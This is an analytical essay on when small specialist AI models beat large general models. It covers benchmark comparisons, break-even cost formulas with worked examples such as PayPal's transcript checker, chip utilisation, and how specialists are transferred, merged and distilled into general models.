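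*OraclePhys* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a specialist model on a structural engineering task that required more than sorting text. The model read descriptions of steel building frames and predicted which storey would deform most under a sideways load. Engineering software supplied the exact answers. The researchers trained the model, which has eight billion weights, on about 4,000 frames with three or four storeys, then tested it on frames with five or six.

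On the harder test frames, Claude Opus 4.8 picked the right storey about half the time, close to the score of a formula that takes 30 lines of code. Even with 32 worked examples in its prompt, it scored 30 percentage points below the trained model. But Opus had no tools, and Li and colleagues think a general model with tools would probably solve the task. It could write the formula itself or run the engineering software. The specialist's advantage is that it answers directly from the description, which matters less to a customer who only wants the right answer.

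### General systems that overtook specialists

The best-known cases of general systems beating specialists come from competitions, and the specialists weren't small. OpenAI built one of these specialists, o1-ioi, for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, by giving its reasoning model o1 extra training in programming. Following a strategy that engineers had designed by hand, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem, grouped those that behaved alike, ranked the groups and chose which programs to submit.

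Under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the human field. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just enough for a gold medal. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that its more general model o3 scored 396 on the same problems within the normal limit and without the hand-designed strategy. During training, o3 had learned on its own to write a slow, simple program and use it to check a faster one. It still needed to generate about 1,000 attempts at each problem.

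General models also overtook specialized systems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2024, Google DeepMind entered two specialized systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. People first translated the problems into a formal language that a computer can check. The systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one point short of gold, but some solutions took up to three days. In 2025, a version of Google's general model Gemini read the problems in ordinary language and scored 35 within the contest's time limit, enough for gold. An experimental general model from OpenAI got the same score. Gemini's preparation included a collection of good solutions and some advice on Olympiad problems, so it was somewhat specialized.

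These cases don't isolate the effect of generality. In each, the general system was newer and had benefited from further research, and a specialist built from it might have done better still. The specialized mathematics systems also had an advantage: a computer could check most of their proofs step by step, whereas the 2025 models wrote theirs in ordinary language and people had to grade them. The cases do show how quickly a new general model can make an expensive specialist obsolete, so anyone who orders a specialist has to consider whether it will pay for itself before that happens.

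General models have since improved a great deal. In August 2025, an OpenAI system made from general reasoning models, none of them trained specially for the contest, reached a gold-medal score at that year's informatics Olympiad. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 42 out of 42 on the 2026 mathematics Olympiad problems without tools. The paper also compares six general models on 14 benchmarks from mid-2026. No model led on every benchmark, but GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 97.6% of the best score on each. Picking the best model for each benchmark would have raised that average by only 2.4 points.

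AI companies still train specialists, but often as a step towards a general model. Skills that a model gains in one stage of reinforcement learning tend to fade in the next, so companies train a separate expert in each field, such as mathematics or programming, and combine them using on-policy distillation. Hugging Face lists DeepSeek-V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra among the models made this way, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes combining twelve specialists. These experts are usually as large as the final model, so their advantage comes from their training. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) reports that five image-and-text models, each specialized from the same base model, led in their own fields and trailed in the others.

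Specialization helps, but a developer can build much of the benefit into the next general model. A specialist that depends on private data is more likely to keep its advantage, because a general model is unlikely to learn one company's rules for checking calls unless the company supplies them.

### Tasks that favour a specialist

A fixed answer format helps a small model by giving it less to learn. This partly explains why AI agents had their clearest early successes with specialists for function calling. On the literary relation-extraction tests, about 13% of GPT-5.4's answers weren't on the permitted list, compared with 0.1% for the best specialist. But software can force a general model to choose from a list, so this advantage alone doesn't justify training a specialist.

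Stable rules matter because changing a rule can mean retraining the specialist. A classifier like RoBERTa must be retrained even when someone adds a single relation to its list of labels, since it can only give labels it saw in training. A long list can favour the specialist as long as it doesn't change. Jev did not match the published method on any of the five test sets with more than 300 possible labels, many of which are hard to understand from their names alone.

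Many examples help most when people can recognize a right answer more easily than they can explain it. When Šuppa and Kopčan added 65 sentences spelling out annotators' hidden rules to Jev's questions, scores rose by 2.5 points. The full set of improvements, which also included learning from labelled examples, raised scores by 14.4 points. If a customer can write the rules down completely, a prompt may be enough.

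When answers are easy to check, a developer can produce those examples in bulk and find out whether the specialist works. The kind of answer used in training also matters. Li and colleagues trained models on the same building frames with different labels. The model that learned from full rankings of the storeys found the weakest one in 86% of the taller frames, up from 25% before training. The model that learned only whether each building passed or failed showed no detectable improvement at finding it. A company with thousands of records marked "approved" or "rejected" may therefore have less useful training data than it thinks if it wants a specialist that can identify the problem.

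Small specialists also suit tasks that need little extended reasoning. Small models can learn to reason at length, as the one that scored 74.4% on AIME did, but it had a strong teacher and plenty of practice problems. A large general model is usually the better choice when each case needs a new approach.

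## When is a specialist cheaper?

A small specialist usually costs less per answer than a large general model, but its owner has to pay for building it before it answers anything. Let F be the first-use cost, g the general system's cost per task, and s the specialist's. After N tasks, the general system has cost gN and the specialist F + sN. The two totals are equal at the break-even volume:

N* = F / (g − s)

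A specialist never pays for itself if its cost per task, s, is at least as high as the general system's, g. If s is lower, the number of tasks needed to recover the cost of building the specialist depends on the difference between s and g, not their ratio. For example, a specialist that does a task for one cent instead of ten saves $9,000 after 100,000 tasks. If the costs are a thousandth of a cent and a hundredth of a cent, the specialist is still ten times cheaper, but saving $9,000 takes 100 million tasks.

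### Ten thousand checks a day

PayPal's transcript checker is a favourable case for a specialist because the volume is high. At 10,000 checks a day, Manoharan and colleagues put the monthly bill at $4,020, compared with $7,500 for GPT-4o. The saving is $3,480 a month, or 1.16 cents a check. They don't report the first-use cost. If it was $20,000, the checker would break even after about 1.72 million checks, or 172 days. Against Claude Opus, the most expensive model in their comparison, it would break even after 48 days.

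Volume also affects s, because the rented chip costs $134 a day however many calls it checks. The company needs 5,360 checks a day to match GPT-4o's price, and more than that to recover any of F. At 20,000 checks a day, the saving rises from $116 to $366 a day, and the company recovers $20,000 in 55 days.

The rent comes to $5.58 an hour for an Nvidia A100, which looks high because Rank and colleagues assume $2.50 to $3 for the newer H100. At those lower rents, the company would break even in 105 to 112 days.

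The calculation also assumes that the checker is as accurate as GPT-4o, but a test on 53 calls is too small to establish that. If the checker makes one more mistake per 100 calls than GPT-4o, and each mistake costs $1.16 to correct, the entire saving disappears. Cheaper alternatives to GPT-4o are also now available.

### Ten thousand cases a year

*DeepLens Diagnosis Agent* (Bayeshi, Kocaman and colleagues, 2026) describes a medical system built around a seven-billion-weight specialist. The system extracts the facts of a case, searches the medical literature, lists possible diagnoses, compares the evidence for each and picks one. The paper puts the system's cost at 0.72 cents a case, against 1.28 cents for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

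A hospital group with 10,000 annual cases would therefore save $56 a year. (A caption in the paper gives $280 to $560, which contradicts the paper's own prices.) At $56 a year, the group would need 357 years to recover a first-use cost of $20,000.

Even the $56 depends on paying for a chip only while it is in use. The model's share of each case takes 11 seconds, so 10,000 cases a year keep a chip busy for about 31 hours. Renting a dedicated chip year-round at $2.50 an hour costs $21,900, or $2.19 a case, which is 171 times Gemini's price.

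The figure of 0.72 cents per case is also uncertain. If a case takes 11 seconds, that figure implies a chip rent of $2.36 an hour, which is reasonable. But Bayeshi and colleagues also report 24,000 tokens per case and a chip that processes 1.3 to 1.5 million tokens an hour, so each case would take about a minute and the implied rent would be only about 42 cents an hour. At $2.50 an hour, a case would cost over four cents even if the chip never stood idle, more than three times as much as with Gemini.

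Greater accuracy would be a better reason for a hospital to choose this system. It got 60% of test cases right, compared with 50% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Roughly 1,000 more correct diagnoses a year would matter far more than $56. But Claude answered from a single prompt, while the system used a five-stage process. Much of its advantage probably comes from that process, because the same small model scored only 24% without it. A general model might gain from the process too, but Bayeshi and colleagues didn't test Claude or Gemini with it.

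### Paying for idle chips

In both examples, the specialist's cost depends heavily on how busy its chip is. At two seconds a check, PayPal's chip could handle 43,200 checks a day, even one at a time. It handles 10,000, so it is idle about 77% of the time. If it were always busy, each check would cost 0.3 cents instead of 1.3. General services have less idle time because they pool requests from many customers, who pay only for the tokens they use.

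Xiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Aegaeon*, measured wasted chip capacity at Alibaba Cloud, which sells access to many models. Of 779 models, 94% received 1.35% of the requests but occupied 17.7% of about 30,000 chips. Per request, these rarely used models took up about 16 times as many chips as the popular ones.

One remedy is to load a model only when somebody asks for it. This helps less than it might seem to, because a language model takes a long time to finish an answer. Suppose there are M models, requests for each arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each answer takes T seconds. The expected number of models in use at any moment is

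M(1 − e^(−λT))

At Alibaba, the rarely used models each received about one request every 27 seconds, and an answer took about 17 seconds. With 100 such models, about 47 are in use at once. If each needs its own chip while it answers, the company needs about 47 chips to handle fewer than four requests a second.

Xiang and colleagues' system, Aegaeon, can pause one model partway through an answer, load another onto the same chip, and later return to the first. They reduced the switching time to under a second, and in tests one chip could serve up to seven models. In Alibaba's own service, Aegaeon cut the chips needed for 47 models from 1,192 to 213. Average chip use rose from 13–34% to 48%, which still left spare capacity. Pooling also requires users to tolerate some delay. When the researchers cut the permitted delays to a fifth of their original length, Aegaeon no longer did better than a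 system that keeps two models permanently on each chip.

Adapters can save more because requests for different adapters on the same base model can be processed together in a batch, which uses the chip more efficiently. Requests for different models can't share a batch. *The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) reports that an Nvidia B300 running a model with 1.7 billion weights produced 445 tokens a second for one user and 2,346 in total for sixteen. At a fixed rent, that makes each token 5.3 times cheaper, although each user waits three times as long for it. The paper comes from a company that is designing a rival chip and so has an interest in showing how inefficient current ones are, but the measurements are straightforward.

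Xiang and colleagues note in slides about Aegaeon that the number of models is growing faster because services such as Tinker let customers fine-tune their own. These specialists can easily share chips if they are adapters on a few common base models, but more of them will need a system like Aegaeon if they are separate full models.

### What goes into the first-use cost?

Training is now a small part of F. Ten hours on an H100 cost up to $30, according to estimates by Rank and colleagues. They estimate that the AI agent that does the training costs $600 to $750 per run for Claude Opus 4.6. A run seems to mean all 28 combinations of model and test, because the model calls for one specialist in an earlier example cost only $4.62. The agent would then cost $21 to $27 per specialist, bringing the total for one attempt to at most about $57.

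The table gives a rough estimate for a job like PayPal's. It assumes that labelling a call takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour and that an engineer costs $100 an hour.

| Part of the first-use cost | Amount of work | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training by an AI agent | Five attempts | $285 |
| Labelling training examples | 219 calls | $2,200 |
| Labelling test examples | 600 calls | $6,000 |
| Connecting the specialist to other software | Two weeks | $8,000 |
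| Total | | about $16,500 |

The test set is larger than PayPal's because reducing the margin of error to three percentage points takes about 600 calls.

However, a company would also need test calls and connecting software for a general system, so F should include only the extra cost of choosing the specialist, about $2,500 here. PayPal's saving of $116 a day would cover that in about three weeks, so the case for a specialist is much stronger when the company has already set up and tested a general system for the same job.

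*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak et al., 2025), a position paper from the chipmaker NVIDIA, recommends starting this way. A company records the general model's prompts and answers, removes private information, and sorts the requests into groups of similar tasks. It then fine-tunes a small model for each group. As a rule of thumb, the paper suggests 10,000 to 100,000 examples, far more than PayPal used. Labelling 10,000 by hand would cost $100,000 at the rates above, but the general model's past answers can serve as labels at no extra cost. Those answers will include the general model's mistakes, so people still need to check a sample. The company also learns from the records how often each task comes up before it pays for a specialist.

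A specialist needs upkeep after it is deployed. Belcak and colleagues advise retraining it periodically as usage changes. If upkeep takes an engineer one day a month, at $800 a day, PayPal's monthly saving falls from $3,480 to $2,680, and the time needed to recover $20,000 rises from 172 days to 224.

### Who pays for the general model?

These estimates leave out the cost of training the base model, which was central to the critique of Drexler's proposal that appeared about four years later. In the critique's invented example, each separately trained model costs $1 trillion, while a general model costs $999 billion to train once and $1 billion to adapt to each task. The two approaches cost the same for one task. For 100 tasks, separate training costs $100 trillion, while the general model with its adaptations costs about $1.1 trillion, or $11 billion per task.

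The cheaper approach still produces 100 specialists, but it changes who pays for them. With separate training, each industry pays for its own model, and a task worth less than $1 trillion isn't worth automating. With a general model, one developer has to spend $999 billion before it can serve anyone, then recover the money from customers with many different tasks. The critique therefore predicted that a few large companies would supply the base models. It also predicted that automation would spread quickly once those models existed, because each further task would cost so little.

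A company that orders a specialist may pay nothing for the base model. PayPal's team started from Llama, whose training Meta had already paid for. Developers that sell access to a general model recover some of its training cost through g. Du (2026) compared 18 models in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* and found that a 1% higher training cost went with a 0.43% higher price. This fits the idea that developers spread the cost over many users, but with so few models the evidence is weak. The market is still concentrated, though competition has increased. Du estimates that the four largest suppliers had 81% of it in early 2026, down from about 95% three years earlier.

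Specialists could eventually undermine this arrangement. If they took over most of the paying work, general services would earn less money for training the next base model. Developers might then charge more for permission to adapt their models, which would raise F.

According to the critique, specialists would still cost less to run, because a developer can shrink a fine-tuned model as far as the task allows. Translation, for example, probably needs much less computing than managing a company, which benefits from very broad knowledge.

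### Are small models 10 to 30 times cheaper to run?

Belcak and colleagues argue that most of the work inside AI agents is narrow and repetitive, and that small models can do it at much lower cost. They write that serving a model with seven billion weights takes 10 to 30 times less response time, energy and arithmetic than serving one with 70 to 175 billion. That range is close to the ratio of the models' sizes, 10 to 25, and is a reasonable estimate for models that use all their weights on every token.

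Many recent general models use only some of their weights for each token. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion weights but uses 13 billion per token, less than twice as many as a seven-billion-weight specialist. It still needs enough memory for all 284 billion, which is expensive for one company with occasional requests, but a provider can spread that cost across many customers. Belcak and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist's chips are harder to keep busy than a general model's, and write that "the jury is still out" on whether this cancels the saving. They expect better scheduling software to help, and Aegaeon supports that expectation.

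*From Small to Large* allows a comparison using actual bills. Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026), in *From Small to Large*, put 3,076 multiple-choice medical questions to 14 models in September 2026 and recorded what 12 of them cost. The two MedGemma models are medical specialists, and the rest of those in this table are general models:

| Model | Total cost | Cost per million tokens | Correct answers |
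|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | $0.16 | $0.03 | 65.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.84 | $0.14 | 86.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | $2.78 | $0.16 | 82.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $7.60 | $1.31 | 86.8% |
| MedGemma 4B | $7.84 | $1.41 | 78.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | $8.89 | $1.79 | 87.9% |
| MedGemma 27B | $20.03 | $4.03 | 84.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B was over 40 times cheaper per token than DeepSeek V4 Pro, a larger gap than Belcak and colleagues claim. But it was only about 4.5 times cheaper than V4 Flash, and Qwen 3.5 9B cost slightly more per token than V4 Flash. Qwen also wrote so much that its total cost was more than three times that of V4 Flash. When the researchers removed the answer choices from the questions, Qwen wrote much less and became cheaper than V4 Flash. A small model's cost therefore depends on how much it writes as well as on its size.

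V4 Flash cost a twenty-fourth as much as MedGemma 27B, the larger medical specialist, and answered slightly more questions correctly. Different providers served the two models, so the price difference is an imperfect measure of the difference in running costs. Still, a customer buying access at these prices would have had no financial reason to choose the specialist. A hospital that must keep patient data on its own machines might have one, since MedGemma 27B needs much less memory.

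### The specialist's nearest rival

For many tasks, the specialist's main competitor is now a cheap general model, not the most capable one. If V4 Flash needed 5,000 tokens per PayPal call for the rules, transcript and answer, each check would cost 0.07 cents at 14 cents per million tokens. Checking 10,000 calls a day would cost $7, while the chip that runs PayPal's specialist costs $134 a day. At that volume, the specialist would need some advantage other than price. PayPal's team also wanted to keep the transcripts in-house, and nobody has tested V4 Flash on these calls.

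Sharing a chip would lower the specialist's cost too. Suppose a provider ran the adapter on a shared copy of Llama at the base model's price, and each check used 1,350 tokens, the average for PayPal's training examples. Then 10,000 checks a day would cost about 42 cents. That would make the specialist 17 times cheaper than V4 Flash, well within Belcak and colleagues' range, but it would save only about $6.60 a day. Recovering $20,000 would take more than eight years, and even $2,500 would take over a year.

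At that volume, most companies would do better to use the general model, even though small models are much cheaper to run. But a service that checked a million calls a day would save about $660 a day and recover $20,000 in a month.

### Falling prices

The calculations so far assume that prices stay the same. Suppose that g falls by a factor of k each year while s stays fixed. After t years the general system costs g/k^t per task, so the specialist stops saving money when

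t = ln(g/s) / ln k

With k = 6, a specialist that starts ten times cheaper keeps its saving for about 1.3 years. PayPal's checker starts only 1.9 times cheaper than GPT-4o, so its saving would end after 127 days. By then it would have saved about $6,600, a third of a $20,000 first-use cost. If prices stayed constant, it would break even in 172 days.

Estimates of k vary widely. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) calculated what it cost to run models on standard tests between April 2024 and November 2025. Among the best-value models, the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They attribute a factor of about 3 to better algorithms and the rest to cheaper hardware and competition. On graduate-level science questions, the price fell by a factor of 31 a year for the highest range of scores and 1.7 for the lowest.

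If simple jobs follow the lower end of that range, specialists have more time to pay for themselves. With k = 1.7, PayPal's checker would save about $22,000 over 14 months, just enough to cover $20,000. Du's estimates for cheaper models are similar. The price per token halved every 1.1 years for the cheapest class of models and every 1.55 years for the middle class, which gives k of about 1.9 and 1.6. The most expensive models showed no clear trend. These curves fit the data poorly. Models within each class also improved, so the price of a fixed level of quality must have fallen faster than the price per token.

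The research organisation Epoch AI also puts the decline at a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Its *How persistent is the inference cost burden* warns that the decline may slow, because models below a certain size probably can't do general work as agents. Test scores may also exaggerate the decline, since heavily distilled models tend to do better on standard tests than their overall ability would suggest. A company should therefore try a cheap model on its own calls before assuming that it can replace a specialist.

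Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running leading models, by contrast, rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. For a company that switches to each new leading model, g could rise. An older specialist that still does the job well enough would then save more each year, but so would an older general model.

### Rebuilding on a newer base model

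The specialist's owner can also benefit from cheaper chips and better software, which reduce s without any retraining. If s falls by a factor of h each year, k/h replaces k in the formula, and the saving lasts longer.

The owner of a specialist has to rebuild it to benefit from better base models. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's test, Llama 3.1 8B, which PayPal adapted, answered 67% of questions from the US medical licensing exam correctly. Qwen 3.5 9B, almost the same size and 20 months newer, answered 92% correctly. A newer model with half the weights might therefore match an old specialist while using about half the computing per token.

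Rebuilding means paying F again, although the company can reuse its labelled examples and test calls. The new training might cost only a few hundred dollars, but someone still has to examine the new model's mistakes. The smaller model saves nothing if it runs on the same half-idle chip at the same rent, so PayPal would have to move it to a cheaper chip or share the existing one. If that cut the rent from $134 to $67 a day, a $2,500 rebuild would pay for itself in about 37 days. The company should first check the current price of a general system, because even the improved specialist could cost more than the latest cheap general model.

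## What does a general system gain from learning many tasks together?

A general system can use what it learns from one task on another, and it can handle a request that needs several skills at once. But tasks can also interfere with each other, because training on one can undo what the model learned from another. In recent experiments with careful training, the net loss in performance compared with separate specialists was small. Specialists can also share learning, but mostly through a general model they have in common.

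Transfer is positive when learning one task improves performance on another, and negative when it makes performance worse. *Distral* (Teh, Bapst and colleagues, 2017) gives a simple positive case. A simulated agent had to reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a corridor, and each task put the goal in a different place. Wherever the goal is, an agent that has entered the corridor should keep going the same way. Agents that shared this lesson learned much faster than agents that learned each task alone. The *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives a negative case. A general model from the Chinese company Xiaomi learned the skills of several specialist models, and its score on a creative writing test fell from 90.1 to 86.2 in the process.

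### Drexler's doubt

In 2019, Drexler cited the *Distral* paper as evidence that transfer is difficult even among similar games. He asked why anyone should expect a compelling advantage from training one system on radically different tasks, such as conversation and driving.

The paper supports him only in part. Teh and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, started from a known problem. When one network learns several tasks, the corrections from one task can act as noise for the others, or one task can dominate the training. Their method gives each task its own policy, which is a rule for choosing actions, and adds a shared policy that captures what the tasks have in common. Leaving aside the lower weight on later steps, training maximizes the total of this quantity over all tasks and steps:

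reward − a · ln(πᵢ / π₀) − b · ln πᵢ

Here πᵢ is the probability that task i's own policy gave to the action it took, π₀ is the probability that the shared policy gave to the same action, and a and b are constants. The second term penalizes a task's policy for differing from the shared one. The third rewards variety, so that early success on an easy task doesn't stop the agent from exploring the harder ones. The shared policy moves towards the average of the task policies.

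The researchers compared this method with training a separate network for each task and with training one network on all of them, using three groups of tasks in a 3D world. On eight mazes, which were the most alike, their method learned faster and finished with better scores than either alternative. The single network was unstable on the mazes, where some runs never learned well and others learned and then got worse. On four navigation tasks, the new method again outperformed both alternatives. On eight games of laser tag, which varied most, it clearly outperformed the single network but was not significantly better than separate training.

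So Drexler was right about the usual way of sharing a network in 2017, but the same paper showed that a better method could make sharing helpful when the tasks were similar. That method also kept a separate policy for every task, which makes it closer to a set of services that learn from one another than to the single undifferentiated system he was arguing against.

The method was limited by its assumption that every task offered the same possible actions. *Knowledge Flow* (2019), which presents a rival method, adds that *Distral* can't reduce a teacher's influence when the new task is very different from the old ones, which risks negative transfer.

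### Sharing in language models

Text removes one of these limits, because a language model always chooses the same kind of action, the next token. Drexler's own report contains an early example. Google trained one translation model on 12 language pairs, using 278 million weights, the same number it had used for a single pair. The model translated slightly worse than the best single-pair models, so the gain was mainly in needing fewer weights, since 12 separate models would have needed about 3.3 billion. Inside the model, sentences with the same meaning had similar encodings whatever their language, so much of what it learned from one pair could be used for the others.

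Training on one kind of work can also improve a model's performance on others. Xiaomi's team trained a model with reinforcement learning on about 120,000 programming environments, where it edited files, ran commands and had its work checked by tests. According to the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report*, the model also improved at other agent tasks, mathematics and general reasoning. The team concludes that it learned broadly applicable problem-solving skills, which is plausible, although the experiment doesn't identify which skills carried over.

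Training on many tasks can still cause interference between them. The same report describes a "see-saw" effect in which improving one skill makes others worse, and much of the recent work on training general models is meant to control it. The evidence also comes mostly from text tasks, so while it is a reasonable answer to Drexler's doubt about unrelated subjects, it is a weak answer to his example of pairing conversation with driving.

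### What a specialist forgets

Fine-tuning changes weights that a model's other abilities depend on, and if the new examples don't exercise those abilities, nothing corrects the damage. Researchers call this forgetting. *Open-MOPD* (Gao, Chi and colleagues, 2026) studies a three-billion-weight model that had already learned mathematics, programming and instruction following. In one comparison run, further fine-tuning raised the model's mathematics score from 18.0 to 23.4 but lowered its instruction-following score from 41.5 to 36.9.

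Forgetting caused by an adapter is reversible, because software can remove the adapter before the model does other work. The owner of a specialist may also not care about the loss. PayPal, for example, does not need its transcript checker to write speeches. But the loss becomes a problem when a request falls just outside what the specialist was trained on.

Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested requests of this kind in *In-Context Adapter Generation for Compositional Generalization in Large Audio Language Models*. They used Kimi-Audio, a seven-billion-weight model that answers questions about recordings, and trained adapters on about 4.5 million examples of tasks such as comparing two voices. Then they asked for new combinations, such as identifying the language of whichever person speaks for longer. The table compares a familiar type of task with these "selection" tasks, where the model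 must choose a recording and then do something with it. The first column gives accuracy, and the other two give scores relative to the best system on each task.

| Kimi-Audio with | Familiar comparisons | Selection tasks | Average of five task groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 11.6 | 79.2 | 57.6 |
| A small adapter (rank 4) | 69.0 | 91.1 | 92.0 |
| A large adapter (rank 80) | 72.6 | 67.4 | 86.8 |
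| An adapter generated for each instruction | 72.8 | 99.3 | 98.4 |

The large adapter did better than the small one on familiar comparisons, but on selection tasks it did worse than the model with no adapter, a case of negative transfer. A company that tested only on familiar requests would have chosen the large adapter over the small one and discovered the problem later.

Even the small adapter had trouble combining skills. It identified a speaker's language correctly 95% of the time when that was the whole request, but only 75% of the time when the request also asked for the speaker's gender and a transcript. The generated adapters got 99.7% on the combined request. All of these adapters had trained on many tasks, so an adapter trained only on language identification would probably do even worse on the combined request.

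### How separate specialists can share learning

Drexler argued that specialized services can share learning through reuse. Training a service for a task in one setting also trains it for similar tasks elsewhere, so every system that calls the service benefits. He also proposed fine-tuning the nearest existing service for each new task, which carries over what that service has already learned. He called the wide use of focused skills a powerful form of transfer learning.

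With fine-tuning, however, learning passes only from the original model to the new one. If a company builds an insurance-call checker from its debt-call checker, and the new one later learns to recognize another way of disclosing that the caller is an AI, the debt checker doesn't improve until someone retrains it. Choosing the starting model also takes some trial and error. *No Pain, More Gain* (2026), a study of how to combine specialists, found that a stronger starting model doesn't necessarily produce a better result after further training.

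Specialized systems built on a common base model also share everything the base model learned in training, which is probably the largest form of sharing in use today.

Another approach is to merge adapters after training. Suppose N adapters each change the base model's weights by the same amount, in unrelated directions. Averaging the changes leaves each adapter with 1/N of its original effect. Adding them keeps each at full strength, but the combined change is √N times as large as any single change, and the model may stop working properly.

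Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Merger*, found that adapters trained separately on different passages point in almost unrelated directions, with average cosines between 0.001 and 0.025. Adapters from a hypernetwork are more alike, with an average cosine of 0.14 for Doc-to-LoRA, the document method described earlier, and 0.89 for a similar system called SHINE. The researchers therefore merge earlier, by combining the numbers that the hypernetwork computes for each document and having it generate a single adapter from the result.

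This beat most other ways of merging, but the losses were still large. The table gives scores out of 100 for questions about short passages:

| Adapters used | Doc-to-LoRA | SHINE |
|---|---|---|
| A separate adapter for each passage | 66.8 | 56.8 |
| One merged adapter for 2 passages | 50.7 | 50.2 |
| One merged adapter for 5 passages | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| One merged adapter for 10 passages | 21.0 | 30.2 |

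Adding ten Doc-to-LoRA adapters together gave a score of only 0.6, partly because the merged adapter has to store ten passages but is no bigger than an adapter for one.

If each question concerns one passage, there is little reason to merge adapters, because they are small and quick to load. Merging would be more useful for questions that draw on two documents at once. On a test of such questions, simply averaging the hypernetwork's numbers produced 36% correct answers. The learned method also got 36% at first, and 42% after training on examples that included two-document questions. Yang and colleagues tested only question answering, so their results concern stored facts. It is not yet known whether their method can merge skills, such as reading a contract and drafting a letter.

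### Distilling specialists into one model

Distilling specialists into a general model, as mentioned earlier, combines skills more effectively. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes how DeepSeek trained specialists from one base model in six fields, including mathematics, programming and web search, as well as models for writing and general questions. The specialists then generated training examples for the final model. DeepSeek reports that models trained on these examples scored "only marginally below" the specialists, and that further reinforcement learning closed the gap, but it gives no figures.

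For its next model, DeepSeek switched to on-policy distillation, in which teacher models correct a student model's own answers. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), more than ten specialists taught one student this way, and the method entirely replaced a stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks. Adding teachers needn't add much computing. In the twelve-specialist version in the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report*, each question goes to only one teacher, so the teachers' total computing depends on the number of questions.

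In Xiaomi's report, the best teacher was a separate model on seven of the 12 tests. The merged model beat that teacher on five of the seven, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. It lost by 0.8 points on a test of fixing software and by 6.3 points on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. On average it was half a point behind. The wins may not all be due to positive transfer, because Xiaomi's method by default also rewards the merged model for correct results, which could lift it above its teachers.

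*Open-MOPD* provides a more controlled comparison. The researchers gave one shared starting model three separate courses of reinforcement learning, which produced a specialist in each field. They then tried several ways of getting all three skills into one model:

| System | Mathematics | Programming | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
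| Three specialists, with the right one for each question | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| One model, reinforcement learning on mixed tasks | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| One model, best merge of the specialists' weights | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
| One model, standard distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| One model, improved distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

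Standard distillation kept only 36% of what the specialists had gained over the starting model. Most of the loss came from how training was divided among the tasks. Instruction-following made up 20% of the questions but, because its answers are short, only 1% of the tokens that the student learned from, so mathematics and programming dominated the training. The researchers found little sign that the main cause was specialist teachers pulling the student in conflicting directions.

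The improved method gives each field a target share of the tokens, shifts training towards the field that is furthest behind, and updates the student's probabilities before every adjustment. It kept 83% of the gain and finished 1.1 points behind the specialists. Some of what looks like negative transfer is therefore an imbalance in training that developers can correct. The remaining gap could come from real interference or from the limited capacity of a three-billion-weight model.

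The researchers measured even that small lead with every question sent to the right specialist, using correct labels that a real service wouldn't have. If a misdirected question scores no better than it would with the starting model, the specialists lose their lead once about one question in six goes to the wrong specialist.

Results in other fields are uneven. In *No Pain, More Gain*, a student nearly matched its finance teacher but did poorly at recovering the skills of its medical and tool-use teachers. Starting distillation from a merge of the specialists' weights helped considerably. *P²-MOPD* (2026) adjusts the mixture of specialists' weights throughout training. In the field with the worst result, this raised the student's share of the specialist's gain from below 50% to nearly 90%. How well merging works without distillation depends on the specialists. It closed 67% of the gap between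 the base model and a group of image-and-text specialists in *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, but less than half in a similar study of text specialists.

This practice supports Drexler's view that developers learn skills best in depth, one field at a time. But customers receive a single general model that has most of the specialists' skills. The Xiaomi report suggests repeating the process by giving the merged model further specialist training, which would produce stronger teachers for the next merged model. A mathematics specialist in the second round would then start with what the programming specialist had learned in the first.

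### A request that mixes skills

Suppose a company asks what a supplier owes it for a late delivery and wants a letter demanding the money. The goods cost $200,000 and arrived 24 days late. The contract sets damages at 0.5% of the price per day, up to 10%. Separate clauses exclude the first five days and any delay the customer caused. The company's emails show that it changed the drawings, which accounts for another six days of the delay. That leaves 13 days at $1,000 each, so the supplier owes $13,000.

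Now suppose one specialist reads the contract, another calculates and a third writes the letter. If the reader passes on only the daily rate, the cap and the number of days late, the calculator gets $24,000 and reduces it to the $20,000 limit. The arithmetic is correct, but the company demands $7,000 too much. If the reader also passes on the exclusions and the calculator returns $13,000, the letter writer may still receive only the total. It then lacks the information to explain why only 13 of the 24 days count, or to follow any contract requirement to send notice by registered post within 30 days.

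A coordinator could prevent these mistakes by telling each specialist what to pass on, but it would have to know that an exclusion in one clause changes a sum in another and that a notice clause affects the letter. It would therefore need to understand much of the contract, although Drexler expected coordinators to need little of the specialists' own knowledge. His expectation may still hold for a manager who oversees chemists and accountants.

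Alternatively, every specialist could receive all the documents. The calculator and the letter writer would then have to interpret contracts, which would make them less specialized. They would also repeat work, because separate models generally can't reuse each other's intermediate results, and neither can swapped adapters.

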